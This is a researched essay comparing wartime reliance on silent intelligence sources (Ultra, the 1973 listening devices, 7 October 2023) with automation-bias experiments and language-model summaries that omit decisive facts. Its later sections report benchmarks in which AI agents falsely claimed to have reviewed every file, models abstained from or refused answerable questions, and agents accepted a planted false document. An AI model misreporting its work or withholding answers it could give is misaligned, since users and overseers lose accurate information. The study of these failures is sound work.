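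Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, published 40 years after the war, collects the testimony about this system. It quotes the American writer Howard Blum, who describes battery-powered devices on telephone and cable connections buried outside Cairo. Israeli operators could switch them on remotely to listen in. The leaders became more confident in the devices after May 1973, when they helped show that Egyptian preparations for war were only an exercise. That summer the Egyptians apparently found some other Israeli equipment. To avoid losing the devices as well, Israel began to use them rarely, and only Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, could order operators to switch them on.

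Several witnesses say that Zeira's subordinates asked him to do so in the week before the war and that he refused. On the morning of 5 October Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, asked him whether anything was unusual on the Egyptian lines. Zeira replied, "Totally quiet". David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, later said that he had asked Zeira twice that week whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. Elazar reasoned that if the devices gave no sign of war, "everything is okay".

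A switched-off device is equally quiet before a war and before an exercise, so Elazar should not have changed his estimate at all. Bar-Joseph thinks Elazar and Dayan's mistaken confidence in the devices also made other evidence seem less urgent. They had aerial photographs of unprecedented Egyptian preparations, and they knew that Soviet experts and their families had left Egypt and Syria during the night.

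The witnesses disagree about what happened on the last two days. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, says that Zeira allowed only a technical check during the night of 4 October, and that it ended at least three hours before Zeira answered Dayan. Zeira says he has a document from the operator showing that the devices ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m. on 5 October, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees with Zeira and cites a telegram that listed the lines and the few insignificant things the operator had heard.

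If Zeira is right, his answer to Dayan was true but covered only one night, while Elazar apparently thought the devices had been running all week. Zeira's defence also makes the devices look less useful for warning, since they would have been on about a day before the war and picked up no sign of it. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew the Israelis were listening and sent the final order to attack in paper envelopes. Uri Naaman, then a junior intelligence officer, recalls that the devices confirmed the preparations for war once operators switched them on fully, a few hours before the attack. They might not have done so earlier in the week, when Egypt was still hiding the plan from many of its own troops.

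Aderet (2023), in *The Historian Who Says Israel Didn't Screw Up the Yom Kippur War*, quotes Bar-Joseph's view that the failure was essentially Zeira's alone. Kipnis blames the leaders more, for believing that any source could guarantee a warning. He also thinks Dayan was influenced mainly by the hope that Egypt would give diplomacy another chance. Noam Shapira, who collected signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, doubts the devices would have changed much, because there were enough warnings without them. Most of these witnesses had reputations to protect, and Elazar and Zeira lost their posts after the official inquiry.

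Even so, the case most closely matches the criticism of Ultra, because leaders said under questioning that they had counted on a particular source to warn them. Israel Galili, a minister close to the prime minister, told the inquiry he had been "completely certain" the devices were always on.

But the causes of the silence were different. Ultra was still delivering signals every day in December 1944, while the Israeli devices had produced little or nothing for days. Zeira could have had them switched on, but the Allies could not make the Germans use their radios. Zeira also knew the devices had been off for most of the week, whereas at Bletchley several sections each knew only part of what was missing.

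### The inquiries into 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The Israeli army and the Shin Bet, the internal security service, published summaries of their own inquiries in February and March 2025. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plans for a large attack well in advance, but did not expect Hamas to carry them out. The army found that it had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, and that it had relied on getting a warning before any large attack.

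This last finding resembles the reliance on Ultra, because the army had based its defence of the border on the assumption that intelligence would give it time to send more troops. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Israel's signals intelligence unit had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year earlier, thinking it a waste of effort. If that report is correct, the lack of warnings from those radios was no more reassuring than the silence of the Israeli devices in 1973.

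Unlike the Allies, who never had a decrypt of the German plan for the Ardennes, Israeli officers had a version of Hamas's plan but thought it unrealistic. During the final night, Israeli intelligence also received several signs of unusual activity in Gaza, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed the situation before dawn and decided that an attack was not imminent. In 1944, most of the last-minute reports from prisoners and patrols never reached Bradley's headquarters. The 2023 failure therefore fits Betts's argument about warnings that leaders hear and dismiss better than it fits the idea that silence gives false comfort. But the army and the Shin Bet were investigating themselves, and their public summaries leave out most details of secret sources, so it is hard to judge how much any particular source's silence reassured them.

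## Experiments on people who rely on accurate automated aids

The students and mechanics who judged fault trees saw only a diagram. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have also studied people working with an automated aid, usually a computer that monitors instruments and alerts them when something needs attention. The experimenters make the aid fail a few times and count how often its users notice.

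Psychologists call it an omission error when an automated aid gives no alert and the user misses the event, and a commission error when the aid gives a wrong instruction and the user follows it. "Automation bias" covers both, and "complacency" usually means poor monitoring of an automated system. Before Kasserine the Allies made something like a commission error, because decrypts led them to expect the attack farther north. They have also been accused of taking Ultra's silence before the Ardennes offensive as a sign of safety. That would be an omission error, so experiments on omission errors are the most relevant to that charge.

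### The flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's "reliability" was the percentage of malfunctions it detected, which for Ultra would be coverage. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

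After about 20 minutes, people with constant coverage were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than people with changing coverage. This suggests that people check less when an aid's performance stays the same. It does not show that better coverage makes people less watchful, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor. Ultra's coverage changed a great deal as Bletchley gained and lost keys, but an officer who received signals every day saw much less of that change than the codebreakers did.

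Participants who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether or not coverage was constant. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. This suggests that divided attention is a cause, whatever people believe about the aid.

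The best-known experiment on omission errors is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the set-up in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

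There were 100 events across eight trials, each lasting just over eight minutes. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. The table below shows the average number of events each group responded to correctly. The figure for wrong instructions without the aid is the total minus the other two rows.

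| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct alert | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid therefore caught about 59 per cent. Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent, but only the lower figure fits her totals.

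Over all 100 events, people with the aid did better than people without it by five events, but they did worse on the events where the aid failed. The statement in the published paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it fits those failures. So does the argument in a trade magazine article, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), that the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design.

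The aid's value therefore depends on how much the unannounced events mattered. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly, but lost about four on the wrong instructions and a little over two on the unannounced events. If each unannounced event mattered more than about three times as much as any other, the aid did more harm than good. Similarly, a commander might gain from Ultra on hundreds of small matters but lose more by failing to anticipate one offensive.

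The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Yet they missed many of the events it left out. This fits poorly with the usual account of Ultra, in which officers failed to look elsewhere because they overestimated its coverage. The experiment suggests that people can know an aid has gaps, and even overestimate them, but still not look for what is missing.

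Differences between individual students are harder to interpret. Students who thought the aid had missed or got wrong a larger share of events made fewer errors themselves. Skitka reports this as showing that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but it seems to show the opposite. Anyone who kept watching the gauges would have seen both the events and the aid's failure to announce them, which could explain the correlation. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, missed more unannounced events.

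Neither experiment isolates the effect of accuracy. Parasuraman and colleagues compared aids with steady coverage to aids with changing coverage, and Skitka compared having a good aid to having none. To show that accuracy itself makes people miss things, an experimenter would have to keep the number of unannounced events the same and vary only how often the alerts were true.

### Medical images with nothing marked

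Doctors who read medical images often use software that marks suspicious areas. Researchers can select cancers that the software fails to mark, then test whether doctors find fewer of them with the software than without it. If so, the missing marks have probably misled the doctors or made them less careful.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) used a case from health care to study omission errors with alerting systems. They object to calling all such errors "over-reliance", arguing that several mechanisms can cause them and that training or new procedures will not address every mechanism.

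One such mechanism can be reasonable. If the software marks most cancers, a doctor is right to worry less about a faint shadow it leaves unmarked, even though he will sometimes miss a cancer he would have investigated without it. He is mistaken only if he overestimates how many cancers the software marks.

An officer who became less worried because Ultra gave no warning might likewise have reasoned well from a wrong figure. That would not excuse the errors of Skitka's students, who could have checked the gauges at a glance, and the gauges were always right.

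Doctors may also search less thoroughly before the software has marked anything. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected computer support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when software was helping them find polyps. An officer who looked less closely at patrol reports because he expected Ultra to warn him would be doing the same.

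### Unaided skill after using AI

Pogue's complaint that intelligence chiefs no longer analysed other evidence carefully raises the question of whether people lose a skill when an aid does the work for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. The clinics then used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

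The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the software was on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate, though that difference was not statistically significant.

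The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may find less whether or not they use AI.

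The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was nearly the same before (0.062) and after (0.063). If the decline was real, the doctors may mainly have been missing less dangerous growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no such decline in a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

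| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last periods were not statistically significant in either group. The result for inexperienced doctors is less informative because some performed few examinations in the last period and all had gained experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval in Pedersen's trial extends to a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a larger polyp. Budzyń and colleagues found a 31 per cent fall in the odds of detecting an adenoma. Pedersen's trial therefore makes a decline that large unlikely, at least for larger polyps.

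Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect might therefore fade once people know they no longer have help. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this study a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve over so long a period anyway. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

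These doctors knew when the software was off, much as the Admiralty knew in 1942 that Bletchley could not read the Atlantic U-boat key. Their position was less like that of a staff in November 1944, which was still receiving dozens of signals a day. Even a confirmed loss of skill would show only that people do worse without their aid, not that they assume they are safe when the aid reports nothing.

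### Accepting wrong advice in a military task

Researchers who study automation in national security have mostly tested whether people accept wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

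People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing an adviser as well tested raised that rate by less than two percentage points. Familiarity with AI had a larger effect. After AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had done well in the practice rounds were also less likely to change their answers.

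In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in the same experiment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9 per cent. For only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

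Military education may have helped the cadets, as the authors suggest, but the comparison cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. The authors adjusted for this, but people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

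The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make undue distrust much more common than undue trust. This figure is probably too high. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but it includes about the number of rounds expected if every easier round with an AI adviser were counted. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may already have been right and had no reason to change their answer.

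Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. The researchers interpret this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. However, advisers described this way were no more likely to be right in the experiment, so following the description did not make anyone more accurate. A commander would benefit from a stated level of confidence only if it reflected how often the source was correct. Even an accurate confidence level for Ultra's reports would not show what they had missed.

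Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test omission errors. In rounds without advice, participants could not change their first answer. They also learned that their team had been unable to reach them, so they knew that the lack of advice was not evidence about the aircraft. Many staffs that received Ultra had no such explanation when signals stopped.

### Training, second observers and accountability

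In a second experiment, Skitka tested several possible remedies for both kinds of error. She used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other solved multiplication problems and helped watch the instruments. Some participants received the usual training, which mentioned they could check the aid's instructions. Others learned that they must check them, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

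On average the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and none of the remedies significantly reduced this number. Students who received a direct explanation of the error did make fewer commission errors, following 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Telling students that they must check, showing them the word "Verify" and giving them a partner had no significant effect on commission errors.

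The experiment could have missed a modest benefit of the remedies against omission errors, because its 96 individuals and pairs were spread over 12 combinations of conditions. But there is a plausible reason why training helped with only one kind of error. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid fails to announce an event, they can catch it only by looking at the gauges unprompted.

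A rule that people must check the instruments at fixed intervals, whether or not the aid has raised an alert, might address omission errors more directly, but the experiment did not include one. The closest equivalent for the staffs that received Ultra would have been the warnings about gaps that Bletchley's traffic analysts recommended after the war.

In a simulator experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998, *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*) found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel responsible. If so, a headquarters would gain little by announcing that its intelligence officers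 would be held accountable for mistakes.

The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. This is a reason to be cautious about intelligence officers' postwar accounts of the evidence they had seen and checked.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored an automated aid well when they had no other task, or when the aid's coverage changed instead of staying constant. A headquarters could try to imitate both conditions. It could assign an officer to look only for attacks that Ultra might miss, though he would need access to both the decrypts and the other evidence. Withholding real decrypts to vary coverage would be dangerous, but the staff could rehearse with past signals from which someone had removed the warnings.

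### From a simulator to a headquarters

The students in Skitka's experiments could always find the right answer elsewhere on the screen. An officer in December 1944 had prisoners' stories, engine noise and incomplete photographs, any of which might mislead him, so he could check everything carefully and still not know. The experimenters also chose which events the aid would miss, and these were much like the others, whereas the Germans took special trouble to hide the Ardennes offensive.

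The experiments also provide little evidence about staffs competing for influence. Skitka's pairs shared one screen and had no reason to want each other to fail, whereas Dickson and Sibert each had an interest in showing the other was wrong. Rivalry might have made them check each other's conclusions more closely, or made each dismiss a good warning because of who sent it. None of these experiments varied rivalry or rank, or required a warning to pass through several offices before anyone could act on it, as reports from the front had to in 1944.

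Responding was also much easier in the simulator. A student who noticed a gauge in the red zone only had to press a button, while Bradley would have had to take divisions away from an offensive that he and Eisenhower wanted to continue. A commander who left a quiet sector thinly held might have failed to notice the danger, or he might have noticed it and decided that reinforcing the sector would weaken operations elsewhere too much.

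## Language-model advisers and what they leave out

The automated aids in those experiments either gave an alert or gave none. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to questions, produces fluent paragraphs whether its sources cover a matter well or badly. Armed forces now use such models to summarise information and help with planning. An officer who relies on one could face the same problem as a reader of Ultra, because an answer can be entirely true and still omit the most important fact.

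### How a true answer can omit the decisive fact

Patrols, drones and agents produce reports about the enemy. When an officer asks a question, software searches these reports for the best matches, a step called retrieval. The language model receives only those matches and summarises them. A decisive fact can therefore be missing from the answer because nobody collected it, because the search did not find it, because the model left it out of the summary, or because the officer asked about something else.

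In an invented example, a headquarters defending a river has ten reports from the past night. An officer asks, "Where are the enemy's tanks, and what are they doing?"

| Report | Content | Did the search fetch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Patrols and drones saw tanks near the northern bridge | Yes |
| 5–6 | Artillery supporting the tanks fired in the north | Yes |
| 7 | A prisoner said his battalion was short of food | No |
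| 8 | A patrol in the south saw soldiers unloading pontoons by the river | No |
| 9 | Bad weather stopped all drone flights over the south | No |
| 10 | A civilian said the enemy closed the southern roads at night | No |

The model answers that enemy tanks remain near the northern bridge, that artillery there has been active, and that no report places tanks in the south. All three statements are true, and the officer sends his reserve north. The next night the enemy's infantry crosses the river in the south on the pontoons.

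The search missed report 8 because the report did not mention tanks. It also missed report 9, from which the officer would have learned why nobody had seen tanks in the south. If he had asked where the enemy might cross the river, the search would probably have fetched report 8, but the model might still have left one patrol's sighting of pontoons out of a short summary dominated by six reports about the north. If the patrol had never gone out, no question or search could have found the pontoons.

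Small losses at each step add up. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone reports the decisive fact. If they do, there is a 90 per cent chance that the question covers it, the same chance that the search then finds it, and the same chance that the summary then includes it. The officer will see the fact 58 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A perfect summary would raise this only to 65 per cent.

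To fix an omission, a staff needs to know at which stage it happened. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents investigate cyber-attacks, distinguishes between evidence that was unavailable, evidence the agent did not find, and evidence it found but did not cite in its report. One system produced 22 reports that cited adequate evidence for none of the attacker's actions. In 13 of those cases it had found enough for at least one action, so it would have benefited from better report writing. Another system had found enough in only one of 24 such cases and needed better searches.

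A gap in collection is the hardest kind of gap to notice from the text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had models write daily situation reports on five disasters from social media posts, then scored these and humanitarian organisations' reports on how well they covered 15 topics, such as casualties and food. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, one scoring model gave the best set of machine reports 0.827 and the human reports 0.821, but three others rated the human reports higher.

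Across the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of the official figures were not in the posts. Of the figures in the machine reports, 85 to 90 per cent matched the posts, so an editor checking them against the posts would have found few errors.

Safety training could also cause omissions by making models withhold useful advice. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from models' medical answers. It found more harm from omissions than from bad advice in the two models its plan ranked as most safety-trained. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for bad advice, and GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 and 0.09. But Opus also had the lowest omission score of the six models, which fits poorly with the idea that safety training increases omissions.

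### Tests of whether models notice omissions

Medical summaries provide some of the best evidence on how often models leave things out, because a doctor can compare each summary with the patient's full record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements. The two problems were about equally common in another review it cites, of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, where 47 per cent of summaries had omissions and 42 per cent had unsupported statements.

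A second model could check the first one's summary, but omissions would be harder to check for. Missing information leaves no passage in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*).

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an easier task by showing them the complete original. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and asked 14 models to list the missing lines. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that were really missing. The best average score was 71.2 per cent, and no model scored above 40 per cent on code.

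When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested this way scored about 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86 per cent on code. Removing fewer lines made the task harder, which suggests that a model might not notice when a summary omits a single crucial fact. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7 per cent on average, but anyone who could place the marker would already know what was missing. All 14 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

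A more recent test is closer to real use. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations against the transcript. The notes in each pair were identical except for one error, and the study measured how often the checking model gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Across eight versions of the check, the result was 79 to 94 per cent when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission.

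Fox works for a firm that evaluates AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in showing that standard checks fail. His team also ran the checking model without step-by-step reasoning, to keep costs realistic, and a model that reasoned this way might do better. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a different task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models that reviewed answer keys noticed planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

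People also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. But the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, so their difficulty was not specific to missing information.

### Whether models report that they lack information

A model that cannot answer a question can abstain, for example by saying it does not know. In 2025 the main concern was that models abstained too rarely. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including many questions that had no answer or lacked necessary details. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made the models worse at abstaining by 24 per cent on average. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*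 (2026) also reports that reasoning models abstain less well than ordinary ones, although they often identify the missing information early in their written reasoning.

Some of the newest models abstain too often instead. *FinCutBench* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. When "I don't know" was an option, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose it 96.4 per cent of the time, and was right on 98.4 per cent of the few questions it answered. When it had to choose one of the four answers, it was right 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It could therefore have answered many of the questions on which it abstained.

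An abstention is informative only if a model abstains much more often when it lacks a good answer than when it has one. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. They gave each model two versions of every question, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain.

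| Model | Abstained when the right answer was present | Abstained when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

If half of all questions lacked a right answer, only 54 per cent of Astra's abstentions would fall on those questions, so a user would learn almost nothing from an abstention. GPT-5.6 Sol's rare abstentions would be more informative, because about nine in ten would fall on questions without a right answer. But Sol would still choose a wrong answer to 98 per cent of those questions.

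The models had to answer from memory, and removing the right answer makes no difference to a model that could not have identified it. The small change therefore partly reflects how hard the questions were. No Arctic expert had checked the questions.

Models that could look at evidence did better in *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images. On 12 questions that the images could not settle, each asked three times, ten models each reported insufficient evidence in at least 30 of the 36 runs. Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. But GPT-6 Astra also reported insufficient evidence in 38.8 per cent of runs on recognition questions that did have an answer, mostly without opening an image. An officer who received such a reply could not tell whether the evidence was missing or the model had not looked, much like the Israeli ministers who did not know that the listening devices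 were off.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it does not give the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and the next two models have rates of 11 and 14 per cent. At least one current model therefore rarely invents an answer when it lacks the right one.

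A model that always abstained correctly could still have failed the officer at the river. He asked about tanks, and the model had enough evidence to answer. Tests of abstention measure how a model handles the question it receives, not whether it mentions something important the user did not ask about.

### Where armed forces use these models

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, opened the platform GenAI.mil in December 2025, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. In its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), it promised further models to all its military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, daily users grew from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million in June 2026, and they use the platform for work ranging from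 office tasks to military planning and combat operations.

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent its commanders a wider AI strategy. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* lists Agent Network among the strategy's projects, which is meant to build AI agents that help commanders run battles and make decisions, from planning a campaign to finding and attacking a target. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* also mentions decision-support tools and better intelligence analysis. These broad descriptions of purpose do not show how far any headquarters relies on a language model to judge what an enemy will do.

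They also contain no rule on how a system should report missing information. By the earlier reasoning about silent sources, this is weak evidence that the department has no such rule, because one would more likely appear in a system's technical or testing requirements than in a short project description.

The priority on speed is a better reason for concern. The Decoder reports that the US Navy's strategy, following the department's, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (systems not behaving quite as intended). That pressure may tempt commanders to skip checks for omissions, though some take only seconds.

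### How far the comparison with Ultra holds

A reader has to check a model's accuracy as well as its coverage, because a model composes its own text, whereas a decrypt contained a German officer's words. In practice, though, generals rarely saw the raw messages, because Hut 3, and often an Ultra representative, had edited them first. A model can link each sentence to the report behind it, which makes accuracy easier to check. But the links don't show what the model left out. In the river example, an officer who followed every link would have read only the six reports from the north.

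Gaps in Ultra were sometimes obvious, as when the Admiralty lost the Atlantic U-boat key in 1942. The gap before the Ardennes was harder to see because other decrypts kept arriving. A language model's summary can hide a gap more completely, because the model may write five paragraphs from 200 reports one day and another five from only three reports the next. An Ultra representative could at least notice that his bundle had become thinner.

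The Germans kept the Ardennes plan off the radio without knowing that Bletchley was reading their ciphers. An enemy who knew that a headquarters relied on a model could avoid its sources more deliberately, for example by moving troops when drones could not fly. The enemy could also plant a false report. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of AI research agents, added a single plausible document that directly stated a wrong answer. Agents that accepted the wrong answer had searched less and read fewer of the true records. Searching less may have caused the mistake, or the convincing document may have made them stop looking.

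### More sources and contrary evidence

A model could also have reduced some of the failures of 1944, because it can search far more reports than a staff can read. If every division had entered its reports in a shared database, a model could have compared them in minutes, including the last-minute warnings that never reached the First Army. Pogue's assistant compared the reports by hand only after the war.

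A shared store would have helped only with reports that reached it, and by Von Werlhof's account his lieutenant never sent the platoon's map of German divisions. Agents also do not always ask for missing information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that had to draft a legal document without an important letter. It warned the reader that the letter was missing but never contacted its three teammates, one of which had it. In a different task, another agent noticed that four of eight documents were missing and asked a colleague for them.

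An officer can also ask a model for evidence against its conclusion, or for signs of an attack in each sector in turn. This takes little effort, and in the river example, asking about the south would probably have turned up the pontoons, the cancelled flights and the closed roads.

The answer is hard to judge because a model may report something worrying in every sector. When Fox and colleagues told the checking model to look for missing information in medical notes and answer yes or no, it flagged 40 to 42 per cent of notes with omissions, but also 32 per cent of complete notes. Medical notes are not estimates of an enemy, but a commander who received such alarms from every sector would have little more reason than before to reinforce one of them.

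### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

The simplest remedy is to state with each answer which sources the model has read and which it has not. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents can do this reliably themselves. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. All the files would have fitted in each model's working memory at once.

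In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agents failed to read even one distinctive line of at least one file. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

A statement of coverage should therefore come from the software's record of searches and opened files. The researchers used such records to catch the false claims. In the river example, that record could show that the model had read six of ten reports, and a separate flight log could show that no drone had flown over the south. Bletchley's traffic analysts recommended something similar after the war.

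Smyth's experiment did not test whether readers would use such a record well. The students who judged the fault tree allowed too little for missing branches even after a general warning, so a list of specific gaps seems more promising than a standard disclaimer.

If another model reads the record, it must also interpret missing entries correctly. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models on short sets of facts and rules. In one example, a computer service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval, but the facts mention only the tests. The right answer is that the service may not go live if the record of approvals is complete, and "unknown" if it is incomplete. Each model received the same facts with three different statements of how complete the records were.

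Mistral Medium 3.5 answered 95.6 per cent of all questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 78.5 per cent of the cases where the answer depended on whether the relevant record was complete. The other models ranged from 18.2 to 99.3 per cent on this measure. Mistral Medium and both DeepSeek models erred mostly through caution, answering "unknown" even when the relevant record was complete. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout also made the more dangerous mistake of not answering "unknown" when they should have. When only some records were complete and the relevant one was not, Mistral Small answered "unknown" in just 31 per cent of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 52 per cent.

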